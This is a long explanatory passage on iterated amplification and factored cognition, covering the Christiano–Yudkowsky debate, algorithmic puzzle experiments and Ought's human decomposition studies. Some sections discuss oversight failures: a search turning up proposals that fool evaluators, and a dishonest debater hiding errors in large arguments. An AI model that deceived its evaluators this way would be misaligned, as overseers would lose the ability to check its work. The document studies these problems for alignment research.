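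In replies printed within Yudkowsky's text, Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He considered this ceiling high enough, since he expected that even people with little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers. He also agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. But he argued that systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures, so developers should start with weak agents that are free of these pressures, combine them without introducing new pressures, and repeat. The plan fails if the workers can only make progress by running a powerful search that they don't understand. He described the remaining dispute as one about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it by experiment.

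### The cost of catching up

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. The group would have about 1,900 times as much working time. The sceptic conceded that the group probably could, but did not expect ten million scientists with ten minutes each to match one scientist with a week. Assuming a 40-hour week, the ten million would have about 42,000 times as much working time.

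What separates the two cases is the time that each worker needs to absorb what the others have found. If a shift lasts $T$ hours and catching up takes $c$ hours, then $N$ workers contribute

$$N \cdot \max(0,\; T - c)$$

hours of new thought. The sceptic guessed that catching up might take a day or two out of a week. At two days out of five, 60% of the time is left for new work. If a ten-minute worker has eleven minutes of reading to do, adding more workers achieves nothing.

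This calculation assumes that every worker needs the whole background, which Christiano denied. He argued in the thread that a group can divide the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory consists of two constraints on how the world can be, one worker can represent the first, another the second, and others can question both. He claimed that people can always distribute knowledge this way once they can formalise it. This would include calculus, because a mathematician's intuition is mostly a faster way to get the results that the formal rules would give. The slower method is acceptable in amplification because training never runs the whole tree.

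Another commenter thought that creative work in science and engineering depends on a lot of information that can't be compressed. A player who studies one line of a game may learn something that changes their assessment of every other line, but workers on separate branches of a decomposition tree can't communicate. Christiano answered that a worker who needs the results of another branch can run that whole branch again as a subtask. This would be absurdly wasteful in an organisation of people, but it adds little computation to training.

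Christiano's answer for problems that a person would solve with a creative leap is less reassuring. He suggested that the group could instead search through an enormous number of proposals and evaluate each one. But a search that large also finds proposals that only look good. If one proposal in a trillion solves the problem, while one in a billion is wrong but fools the evaluators, the search will turn up about a thousand convincing failures for every solution. Christiano recognised this danger, and thought the most interesting question for security was whether people could split the evaluation itself into small, safe pieces. He expected evaluating a proposal to require easier searches than finding one, so that the problem would shrink at each level.

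The reply about formal knowledge works best for ideas that somebody has already written down. Many short-lived workers could check a calculus textbook line by line, but this doesn't show that they could have written it. Yudkowsky asked about invention, and Christiano had to rely on search to answer him.

In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break even the design of Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as components of a machine. He was optimistic that there would be good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, he replied that work on easier physics problems was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than he had hoped.

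He had ruled out testing the original example because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. That obstacle has largely gone. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano judged that the advances AI made in mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. But a model that invents a method while working alone on the whole problem wouldn't answer Yudkowsky's objection. The test needs workers who could not do the job alone and who understand what they are doing together.

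### What organisations suggest

Companies look like a counterexample to the Chinese room. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that companies produce things no employee could make alone, and that they rarely go badly off course because executives roughly understand the whole. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from how people work together. In 2022 he described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect it to do better than a finite one. He argued that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies still perform badly because people who can coordinate others are scarce, as are clean boundaries between pieces of work.

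Wentworth's best example is a business owner who needs a lawyer's help with a contract. The owner doesn't know which details of the business matter legally, and the lawyer doesn't know which unusual details to ask about. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. He reports seeing the same problem with product designers and programmers, and with home buyers and honest mortgage advisers. Such pairs have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, for centuries in the case of contracts, but have found no general solution. Dividing the work properly would take someone who understands both sides, and that person would have less need to divide it. Wentworth also cites experiments by Ought in which people who passed a programming puzzle along a chain mostly failed to build on one another's work.

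Assembly lines and competitive markets divide some problems extremely well, and he didn't claim otherwise. But amplification requires subtasks to keep splitting until the model or the person can answer them directly. If 99% of tasks had a good split, and an answer depended on 100 independent splits, all of them would succeed only about 37% of the time. Success on many individual tasks is therefore weak evidence that the full recursion will work.

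The 2018 paper's comparison with human organisations answers part of this objection, since copies of X can collaborate inefficiently, can work in sequence and have no office politics. Wei Dai developed the point about office politics in reply to Wentworth. Nearly all economic theories of why firms exist and why markets fail assume that the participants want different things, and most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear if they all wanted the same thing. Copies of one well-meaning worker might therefore avoid most of the problems companies have, especially if their labour is almost free.

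Wentworth replied that people who share a goal still have to find out what matters to one another. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone schemed for credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic whose residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk. Although they trusted one another completely, the arguments mostly stopped only after they put a price on exposure and let each person decide whether an outing was worth it. Residents could see from the price how much an outing affected the others, which they had not known from goodwill alone.

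He also described a failure that can happen without bad intentions. A worker far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is alarming or persuasive enough, each worker above passes it on. In a tree of 88,573 workers, if one in a thousand produced such a message, there would be about 89 of them for every top-level question. The most alarming or persuasive ones would be most likely to reach the top, whether or not they were true.

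The most useful reply is probably from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who pointed out that elaborate working methods are expensive for a company because it has to teach them to every employee. When every worker is a copy of one model, developers can work out a careful procedure once and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted this difference, but said that if the case for amplification depends on it, researchers should make testing such procedures on people a high priority. Shah also appealed to scale, arguing that 100 rounds with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of $2^{100}$ workers. Wentworth found this less convincing because, in his experience, bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

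The comparison with the lawyer and the owner weakens when the workers are copies of one model, since every copy would have the same knowledge of contract law and the basics of business. Each copy would still lack what the others have learned about the particular case, so Wentworth's evidence bears most on tasks that build up a lot of new context. Training also discards the tree, so a model that has learned from the results of many splits no longer needs to pass messages among its parts. But X can learn only from results that the amplified system reached. The 2018 paper's tolerance for inefficiency helps when a good split takes a lot of work, but not when H can't find one.

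### Splits that hide complexity

An engineer who joined the discussion of Wentworth's argument said that ten people can design a more complex device than one person can, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. Replacing them with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project, the engineer argued. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, and a problem with a chip may disappear once somebody realises that the customer never needed what the specification demands.

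Rafael Harth, who has written at length about factored cognition, proposed that a good split is one that hides complexity, which helps explain such cases. A subtask may take an enormous amount of work, but the rest of the task needs only a short part of the result.

Estimating a tunnel's cost meets this standard. The estimate may take months of soil surveys and thousands of old invoices, but someone comparing two transit designs needs only a figure and a margin of error. Dividing the design of a rail network into northern and southern halves does not meet it, because the best northern lines depend on where the southern lines cross the boundary. If there are ten crossings, each with five possible positions, a worker who designs the northern half without knowing the southern plans would have to report the best design for each of $5^{10}$ combinations, or nearly ten million. The workers could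 instead agree on the crossings in advance, but choosing them well requires thinking about both halves together.

How long an answer must be also depends on what the reader already knows. "The second derivative is negative here" is enough for someone who knows calculus, but anyone else would first have to learn calculus to understand it. Yudkowsky's one-day workers have trouble because they lack the concepts that would make their messages short. H faces a milder version of this problem when X learns useful concepts that H doesn't have.

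It can also be hard to tell beforehand which details a split can safely hide. Suppose the worker who estimates the tunnel's cost notices that moving one station by one street would halve the price. A bare estimate leaves this out, and the worker has no reason to mention it without knowing that the station can move. H can ask follow-up questions, but only about possibilities that occur to H.

### Knowledge without an explicit argument

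Some answers are short enough to pass on but very hard to justify. A physicist may sense that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will work out neatly. The physicist can state this judgment in a sentence, but it comes from having solved hundreds of problems, and they may be unable to give any further reason for it.

After running debates about physics problems, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano used such cases in 2020 to distinguish two ways of knowing something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation. The other is learning from data, by recognising patterns and adjusting beliefs to fit what one has seen. Debate and amplification are mainly suited to checking the first kind. A proof breaks into lemmas, and each lemma into smaller steps, until each step is small enough for a person to check. An expert's intuition drawn from hundreds of cases has no such steps.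 The expert can't list all the cases, and no single case supports the conclusion by itself.

Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often justified in being 90% confident in a claim even when they can't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. They had hoped that debate or amplification could establish anything a model knows as long as a human-readable argument for it existed, even one too large to read in full. They became more pessimistic after finding that a dishonest debater can hide an error in a large argument so well that the opponent can't find it.

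In the 2018 thread, Christiano accepted that no arrangement of small questions recovers a skill like that of Wei Dai's fluent translator. He was willing to lose the skill if the group could relearn it from data. He cared about whether people who had never acquired the skill could still work out, in small steps, how to learn from the evidence.

That lower standard may still leave amplification at a disadvantage. A neural network trained directly on a million medical scans learns the relevant patterns without anyone having to describe them. A tree of workers who each see a fragment of the task would have to rediscover those patterns by explicit reasoning. If the workers recover only some of the patterns, the directly trained network gives better answers, and developers have a strong reason to use it even though nobody can check how it will behave on unfamiliar cases.

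### Imitative generalisation

Christiano's proposed remedy, which he named "learning the prior" and Barnes called imitative generalisation, tries to turn what a network learns from data into knowledge that people can use. It begins with labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and looks for a body of notes $z$, written so that people can understand it, that makes the labels as predictable as possible while still being plausible:

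$$z^* = \arg\max_z \left[ \log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z) \right]$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how likely people thought the notes were to be true before seeing the data, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability they would give to the correct label if they relied on the notes. People then use the best notes, $z^*$, to label new cases, and a model learns to predict those labels.

Imitative generalisation uses human judgment about what is plausible to decide how lessons from old cases carry over to new ones. For example, a network might be trained on scanned reports from 200 tunnel projects, where the projects that went far over budget all went through wet clay and, by coincidence, all have reports with blue covers. The network might learn to rely on the covers, and you could not tell this from its score on old projects. Imitative generalisation would compare two notes, "tunnels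 through wet clay go over budget" and "projects with blue reports go over budget". Both fit the old records equally well, but if people give the first a prior probability of one in a hundred and the second one in a hundred thousand, the first remains 1,000 times more probable. Using it gives a sensible prediction for a clay tunnel whose report has a green cover.

For a capable model, the notes would have to hold much of what it has learned from an enormous amount of data, so they would be far too long for anyone to read. People would then need amplification or debate to judge how plausible the notes are and to apply them to a new case. The method therefore still relies on splitting, but it gives the workers a more definite task. The question of which notes apply to a particular tunnel divides into steps fairly naturally, though nobody can divide a hunch about clay that way.

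Imitative generalisation fails where the most predictive patterns have no description that people could use. The notes would then predict less accurately than an ordinary network, and the original disadvantage would return. A powerful search for notes might also find persuasive but untrue ones, just as a search for creative insights might find proposals that fool the evaluators. Barnes and Christiano thought that machine-learning experiments or theoretical work would be better than further experiments with people for studying the problem of trusting what models learn from data.

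### Christiano's view in late 2026

In 2018, Christiano wrote that he felt he was making steady and significant progress on alignment. He is now much less confident in the available methods, although the need to use models to help supervise other models has become more pressing. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”* (2026), he predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. He also expects that training on human feedback, which he helped invent, "will probably break down at some point".

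Christiano's lectures in November 2026 describe current fixes as "promising but partial". Patel (2026) summarises his position in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview from the same month. According to this summary, Christiano expects better graders and repairs to faulty rewards to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will themselves work out a solution while AI research is accelerating.

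These judgments concern alignment methods in general, so they don't count against decomposition in particular. They do make the question that Christiano and Yudkowsky left open more important, because people who ask AI systems for a solution will need a way to check a long piece of research that they could not have produced. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative in case today's methods fail completely, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

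## Controlled experiment: five algorithmic puzzles

The first experiments on amplification tested whether the training loop works, leaving aside the dispute about human reasoning. OpenAI explained in 2018 that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and that working with people would add complications. The researchers therefore replaced H with a short hand-written program. They chose puzzles with known efficient solutions so that they could check every answer X gave, but otherwise pretended not to know those solutions. X learned only from how the program split questions.

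Christiano and colleagues used five puzzles. In each one, X receives a set of facts and answers questions about them. At full size the puzzles look like this:

| Puzzle | Facts given to X | Question | How the program splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A one-to-one rule sending each of 64 items to one of the same 64 | Where does an item end up after $k$ steps? | Take half the steps, then the other half |
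| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions, each setting a variable to a number or computing it from two earlier variables | What is the value of this variable? | Look up the definition, find the values of the two variables in it, combine them |
| Wildcard search | A value for each of the 64 six-digit binary strings | What is the total value of all strings matching a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Put 0 for the first asterisk, then 1, and add the two totals |
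| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How many links lead from one point to another? | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there |
| Union find | 64 points in 8 separate trees, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in this point's tree? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point |

X receives all the facts at once, but the program receives only the question and the replies to its subquestions. It gets facts about the puzzle by asking "primitive questions", such as where the permutation sends a particular item or whether a link joins two points. The software answers these immediately and correctly from the puzzle's data. Primitive questions are the experiment's leaf tasks. Since their answers and the program's splits are always correct, every mistake comes from one of the two trained models, X or H′ (the model that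 learns to imitate the program).

Training begins with puzzles of size 8 and increases to size 64. The size goes up by one whenever X correctly predicts at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers come from the amplified system, so the rule measures how well X agrees with the system it imitates and doesn't require the true answers. The 85% excludes cases where the program replied with a question mark because its subanswers contradicted each other, since X could learn to predict those without mastering the puzzle. Puzzle size grows separately from recursion depth. The models that Christiano and colleagues trained on true answers for comparison also needed a curriculum of smaller puzzles.

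### Working out a 45th power

Permutation powering shows the recursion most clearly. If $\sigma$ is the permutation, $\sigma^k(x)$ is the item you reach by starting at $x$ and applying $\sigma$ a total of $k$ times. The obvious way to find $\sigma^{45}(17)$ is to look up where 17 goes, then where that item goes, and so on for 45 lookups. The program halves the exponent instead:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma\Big(\sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big)\Big)$$

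To compute $\sigma^{45}(17)$, the program applies the 22nd power twice and then the permutation once more, since 45 is twice 22 plus one. Suppose a copy of X returns item 5 as the item 22 steps from item 17. The program queries another copy for the item 22 steps from item 5, gets item 40, and looks up where the permutation sends 40. If that is item 9, the amplified system outputs 9, and X is trained to output 9 directly when given $\sigma^{45}(17)$.

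That took two calls to X and one lookup instead of 45 lookups, but only because X had already learned to compute 22nd powers. Without a trained model, the program would have to split the 22nd powers into 11th powers, those into 5th powers, and those into squares. The full tree contains 31 questions and still requires 45 lookups, so the saving comes from distillation rather than from splitting alone.

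On its way up, X passes through five levels, and the example of 45 happens to touch each of them:

| Powers | Example | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 2 | Two lookups |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | The 2nd power twice, one lookup |
| 8 to 15 | 11 | The 5th power twice, one lookup |
| 16 to 31 | 22 | The 11th power twice |
| 32 to 63 | 45 | The 22nd power twice, one lookup |

Christiano and colleagues gave each level a fifth of the training questions. If they had picked exponents evenly from 2 to 63, about half the questions would have come from the top level and only 3% from the squares and cubes that all the other levels depend on.

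### Results

On all five puzzles, a model trained by iterated amplification learned to answer almost as well as one trained on the true answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce its training answers as well as learn from them. The researchers generated these answers in parallel on a second machine, so the elapsed training time did not increase.

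The methods differed more in how much outside help they needed. Supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification called the hand-written program 6,000 times for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutation powering, 10,000 for wildcard search, 20,000 for union find and 24,000 for shortest path, and H′ did the rest of the splitting. At one minute per item, a person working full time would need ten weeks for 24,000 splits and more than 160 years for 20 million labels.

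These figures somewhat understate the human input that amplification would need on realistic tasks. A rule for halving an exponent fits on one line, so H′ had very little to learn. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more examples and perhaps a good language model as H′. The count also omits the primitive questions, which software answered correctly throughout training. Looking up a fact in a document takes almost no effort, but a person would have to spend time judging whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

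### How each level trails the one below

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues plotted the accuracy of X and of the amplified system separately for each range of powers. The amplified system becomes accurate on squares and cubes almost immediately, because it needs no help from X to compute them. Once X catches up on these, the amplified system can answer the 4th to 7th powers. The same pattern repeats for higher powers, and X's accuracy on powers 32 to 63 is the last to rise.

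At each level, X is less accurate than the amplified system, which is less accurate than X one level down because it needs two right answers from X. If X gets 95% of the 22nd powers right, the amplified system gets about 90% of the 45th powers right. When X improves to 99%, the amplified system reaches about 98%. The software discards each answer after X has trained on it about ten times, so the earlier, worse answers don't stay in the training data for long. Accuracy drops each time the puzzles grow and then recovers, which gives the curves a sawtooth shape.

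These curves are direct evidence that a model can use the levels it has already learned to learn the next one. The program could work out squares and cubes by lookup, but X learned everything it knew about the 45th power through its own answers about smaller powers. Five levels are few, though, and Christiano and colleagues did not test how many more could be learned this way.

A loop like this can also become unstable. If X briefly gets worse at 22nd powers, its wrong answers enter the training data for 45th powers. To guard against this, the amplified system used a running average of X's weights over about 1,000 training batches (Polyak averaging) instead of the latest version of X. Early experiments suggested that this made training steadier without noticeably slowing it. Averaging reduces the effect of temporary errors, but it doesn't correct mistakes that X makes consistently.

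### A split that asks the same question again

The shortest-path puzzle does not divide neatly into levels. To find the distance from $x$ to $y$, the program first checks whether a link joins them. If so, the answer is 1. Otherwise it asks X for the first point after $x$ on the path, checks that this point is a neighbour of $x$, asks X for the distance from there to $y$, and adds 1. This part resembles the exponent example, since the distance from the new point to $y$ is shorter than the distance from $x$ to $y$.

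Finding the first point on the path is harder to divide, and the program starts by asking X the same question. A coin toss then decides whether it gets a second candidate by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of $x$. If only one candidate is a neighbour of $x$, the program returns that one, and if neither is, it returns a random neighbour. If both are neighbours, it asks X how far each is from the destination and returns the closer one. (The published listing has the first candidate in place of the destination here, apparently a misprint.) As an ordinary recursive program this would never finish, because each call would start by asking the same question again.

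It works in training because each pass only has to improve on the current X. At first X's suggestions are useless and the program returns a random neighbour. With 128 links among 64 points, a point has two outgoing links on average, so a random choice is right about half the time. X's accuracy would rise from 50% to 75%, then 91%, then 97%, if each point had exactly two outgoing links, only one of them lay on a shortest path, the program always identified the closer candidate, X's errors were independent, and X learned each round's answers perfectly.

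However, two copies of the same model may well give the same wrong answer, and then asking twice doesn't help. The random neighbour still helps in that case, because it doesn't depend on X's answers. Accuracy would rise more slowly, to about 79% after three rounds. The distance comparisons also come from X, so they start out unreliable and improve as X does. The process ultimately relies on the program's ability to check for links.

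An answer can therefore improve even when nobody can split the question into smaller ones, as long as there is a source of new candidates and a way to compare them. For a transit system, candidates are hard to compare, though new ones are easy enough to find.

### Why these puzzles suit amplification

Christiano and colleagues stated that the experiments did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. Human decompositions would be less consistent than those of a program that halves an exponent the same way every time. For example, a person comparing transit systems would ask about tunnels in one case and ticket prices in another, and might be unable to say why.

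The puzzles were also unusually uniform. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that the 2018 experiments trained a separate model for each puzzle, and that the splits produced smaller versions of the same kind of problem. No model had to switch between different tasks, such as estimating costs and looking for risks. Evans and colleagues proposed a follow-up on high-school mathematics in which one model would learn many kinds of split.

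The puzzles also avoid the question of whether one network can replace an exponentially large tree. Evans and colleagues give the example of a small network that can't learn to multiply large integers in one pass, even when trained on the correct products. The 2018 puzzles have efficient solutions, which a network may be able to find.

X was a transformer, and later theory shows what such a solution for permutations could look like in one. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) studies a harder task related to permutation powering, in which $k$ permutations given in the input alternate with $k$ others that the model must learn. It proves that $\log_2 k + 1$ layers are enough, or six layers for $k = 32$. The first layer computes a single step from every starting point at once, and each later layer joins two stretches of equal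 length, doubling the distance covered. Such a network does a lot of work only once that the tree of questions repeats.

Wang and colleagues also found that the easy levels matter even when every label is correct. A broad class of learning methods, often used as a stand-in for gradient descent, needs exponentially many examples or steps in $k$ when trained only on the hardest problems. When the training data covers 1, 2, 4, 8 and more compositions, gradient descent can learn the task from only polynomially many examples. This helps explain why building up through levels works, but the proof assumes correct labels, whereas X in amplification learns from its own earlier answers.

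### Later experiments on arithmetic, mazes and programs

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, had a language model split the problems itself. They first trained it on correct sums of numbers with up to six digits, and on a written procedure for removing the last digits to get a shorter sum. The model then produced its own training data for longer numbers. It shortened a sum several times, guessed the full answer after each step, and took the majority answer. After 22 rounds it could add 29-digit numbers directly with more than 98% accuracy. Errors eventually accumulated and ended the process. Without consistency checks, this happened within a few rounds.

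None of this proves that splitting was necessary. The 2018 comparison was with training on true answers, so we don't know how far X would have got by training on its own unaided answers to slightly harder problems. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on small models, without splitting. A model that could add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first, learned from its own answers to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. On multiplication and finding paths through mazes, errors built up and the method failed until the researchers filtered the answers by length or by majority vote.

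*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly and came closest to repeating the 2018 design. In one task, a small model learned to find routes through a single room, then trained on routes through two, three and eventually thirteen rooms, each made by joining its predicted routes through the separate rooms. In another, it learned to add longer numbers by adding blocks of digits and writing the results side by side. Training on these combined answers extended what the model could do in both tasks, while training on its own unaided answers to the longer problems produced little or no improvement. The addition result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but the examples from Shin's group have the digits in the usual order, which Lee's group found much harder to extend.

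Shin and colleagues separate two sources of error in a training answer. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that at least one subanswer is wrong, and $\xi$ the chance that combining correct subanswers still gives a wrong result. The chance $\rho$ that the combined answer is wrong then satisfies

$$\rho \le \epsilon + \xi$$

so splitting gives better training answers than the model's own direct attempts whenever $\epsilon + \xi$ is below its direct error rate. In the 2018 puzzles the program's rules were exact, which made $\xi$ zero apart from mistakes by H′. Shin and colleagues deliberately let each part fail.

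With weak subanswers, progress stopped early. A model that started with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 19.4% on two to thirteen rooms, while one that started at 99.4% ended at 80.9%. If errors in each room were independent and occurred at the starting rate, the averages would be about 25% and 96%. Compounding errors therefore account for most of the weaker model's failure, but most of the stronger model's errors must have another cause, perhaps imperfect imitation of the longer routes.

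Adding numbers in blocks and writing the block sums side by side gives a wrong total whenever a digit carries from one block into the next. Training on these wrong answers eventually undid the model's early gains. When the researchers removed these cases from the training data, the model kept improving. It even learned to handle carries between blocks, which the decomposition got wrong and the filtered data never contained, presumably by generalising from carries inside blocks.

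In a third task, the model had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. The combining rule took the longer of the runs found in the two halves, so it missed any longer run that crossed the join. When the true run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than any run within either half, accuracy fell almost to zero. Filtering out wrong answers didn't help, because the remaining answers included no examples of the cases the model got wrong.

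Shin and colleagues then moved to less artificial tasks, though the decompositions were still supplied in advance. They trained a language model on 119 individual text-processing commands and had it build longer programs by joining them. On programs of two to six commands, it reached 88% accuracy if all the commands had appeared in joined examples during training, but only 46% if none had, even though it had practised every command separately. Combined answers also helped with questions that require several facts in sequence, such as the year the issuer of a royal proclamation died, and larger models gained more than the smallest. In the first round, 45% of the smallest model's combined answers were correct, compared with 65% of the largest model's, and most of the errors came at the final step.

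## Experiments with people who each see one piece of a problem

In the algorithmic puzzles, a program broke each problem into subproblems, but on realistic tasks a person has to do this. If people can't solve hard problems in small, separate pieces, H has nothing useful to teach. Researchers can test whether people can work this way without training a model, by having people play every role, including X's.

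Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued for such experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Safety research at the time relied on video games and other simple simulated tasks, but problems with human judgment might appear only in discussions of realistic questions. If people stood in for the models, researchers could study those problems without waiting for machine learning to improve. Christiano, who donated to Ought and sat on its board, hoped such experiments would work at scale before models were capable enough to take part.

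Ought set out to test factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can do hard thinking by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks, even if no worker sees the whole problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains why training needs the tasks to be small. The only concrete way Ought knew to turn deliberation into training data was to record people taking explicit actions with little context, for a model to imitate. A developer can collect thousands of ten-minute samples of someone's work, but very few samples that each take ten years.

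### Ten minutes per programmer

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber of Ought ran a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematical insight and a working program. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In 48 hours of work on 40 problems, the players solved four.

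The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. The goal was to count the numbers of up to 40 digits that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program kept a checklist of the digits it had encountered, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. For example, 9876543210 meets both conditions, but the program would have recorded it as having no 9. The faulty line was still there when the last player finished.

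The bug could be fixed by changing one line, but to find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a large program within ten minutes. A good test could have narrowed the search a lot. Exactly one ten-digit number qualifies, so a player could have run the program on ten-digit numbers and noticed, without reading the code, that it found none. Ought listed tests for parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed helpful, but someone in the chain has to think of the right test.

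Players in the relay could also lose a lot of time catching up, a problem central to the 2018 argument about scientists who work for only ten minutes. One player recalled sometimes needing a whole turn to read a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when an earlier one had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which can be done in ten minutes without knowing the larger problem. Some players began labelling their notes so that others could skip parts, and some spent their turns tidying up.

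The players solved only four of 40 problems, but the problems received little work, about 72 minutes on average, and 15 of them had fewer than five turns. Ought concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone on this kind of problem. It had not measured how long the same people would take alone, some of whom couldn't have solved the problems however long they had. Players also needed several attempts to learn to make the next person's job easier rather than push ahead themselves, so practised teams might do much better.

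The relay also differed from amplification because its players worked one after another and could read the whole problem. It tested whether people could build on a stranger's unfinished work, but it didn't require anyone to divide a problem into separate questions.

### Trees of questions

Ought also built a web application, Mosaic, that did enforce separate questions. In late 2018, it held seven one-hour sessions with groups of 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. The groups mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. In most sessions, a participant had 90 seconds to answer a question or split it further. Ought (2018) reported that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy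 nor surprisingly hard", and expected the participants to manage such questions reliably with more time and practice.

The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time. Oracles directly answered subquestions that could clearly be split further, which left more time for those where this was in doubt.

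Oracles also made the experiment more like amplification, with an oracle in X's place. But an oracle knows the answer from reading the whole text, while X must have learned it from earlier splits. A tree with oracles can therefore show that a particular split is useful if the helpers are competent, but not that training would produce competent helpers.

Ought's software could also take over some of the human work by recording and reusing what people did. Derek Elkins, who wrote a prototype called Affable, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After he worked through two small expressions by hand, Affable could evaluate all others automatically. Like H in the complexity theorems, though, Elkins already knew the rules to follow.

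In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of finished answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku, and if a model or an expert can already produce good answers, people only need a way to recognise them. Evaluation also gives a better training signal for a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly, because demonstrations alone don't show which deviations are worse. Scores from a split evaluation could serve as rewards, as in the reinforcement-learning version of distillation.

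In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters, so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it proposed answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a different judge chose between the experts' answers to each one in the same way. The experts couldn't lie about quotations from the review.

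These trees also became too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without answering the main question. To get trees to finish, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore. Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies relied on the rules of this game or on the style of music reviews, so it decided to have its own staff design strategies and test them on trees with a single level.

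### Judging film reviews one step at a time

The most informative of these experiments replaced live questioning with arguments that experts wrote in advance. Ought published it in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about the review that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. They then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, whether or not it was true, and a second expert added quotations to rebut it.

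Judges rated one step at a time without seeing the review. At depth 0 they saw only the main claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges rated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, while others rated how well the quotations supported a single subclaim. Depth-2 arguments averaged just over four steps. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments across 49 claim trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones.

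At least four people rated each step, and Ought combined their ratings by taking a percentile and comparing it with a threshold. For example, if four people rated a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, so the step would fail at a threshold of 50%. The system accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

Ought most wanted to avoid accepting false claims. After seeing the data, it chose separate settings for each depth that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

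| Depth | What a judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The main claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of a two-level argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two further trees that lacked enough ratings at depth 2.)

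Judges who saw only the main claim did little better than the 0.51 they would have scored by rejecting every claim. Arguments helped, which is some evidence that people who see one step can detect a bad argument. But the results don't show that the second level of splitting helped. Depth 2 got only one more claim right than depth 1, and with 49 claims, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points in either direction, even before allowing for the fitted settings. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read than depth-1 judges.

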